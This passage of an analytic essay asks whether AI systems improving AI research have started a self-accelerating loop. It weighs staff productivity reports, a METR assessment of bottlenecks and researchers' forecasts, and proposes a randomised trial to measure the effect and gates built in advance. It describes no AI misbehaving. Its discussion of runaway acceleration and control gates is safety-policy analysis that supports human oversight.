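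However, the return could be rising. According to The Indian Express, staff reported twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity rises 15 per cent with each point, it doubles in about five points. So if the two models are less than five points apart, the self-reports, taken at face value, would mean the loop has passed the threshold.

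Even then, the acceleration might be short or narrow. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, no matter how capable the AI that improves it. AI might also get rapidly better at tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up code, but make little progress on tasks that need good judgement. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion.

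The evidence supports part of the objection. People still direct the research, and the best available calculation suggests that the loop cannot yet sustain its own acceleration. But forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Developers also need time to build gates and learn how well they work. If they waited for proof that the loop is strong, they would be designing the gates when a pause would set them back most.

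In the meantime, developers could measure the missing number. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some research teams get a more capable model and others keep the old one. A developer could run it before giving every team the new model, and the drawback would be a short delay for the teams that keep the old one.
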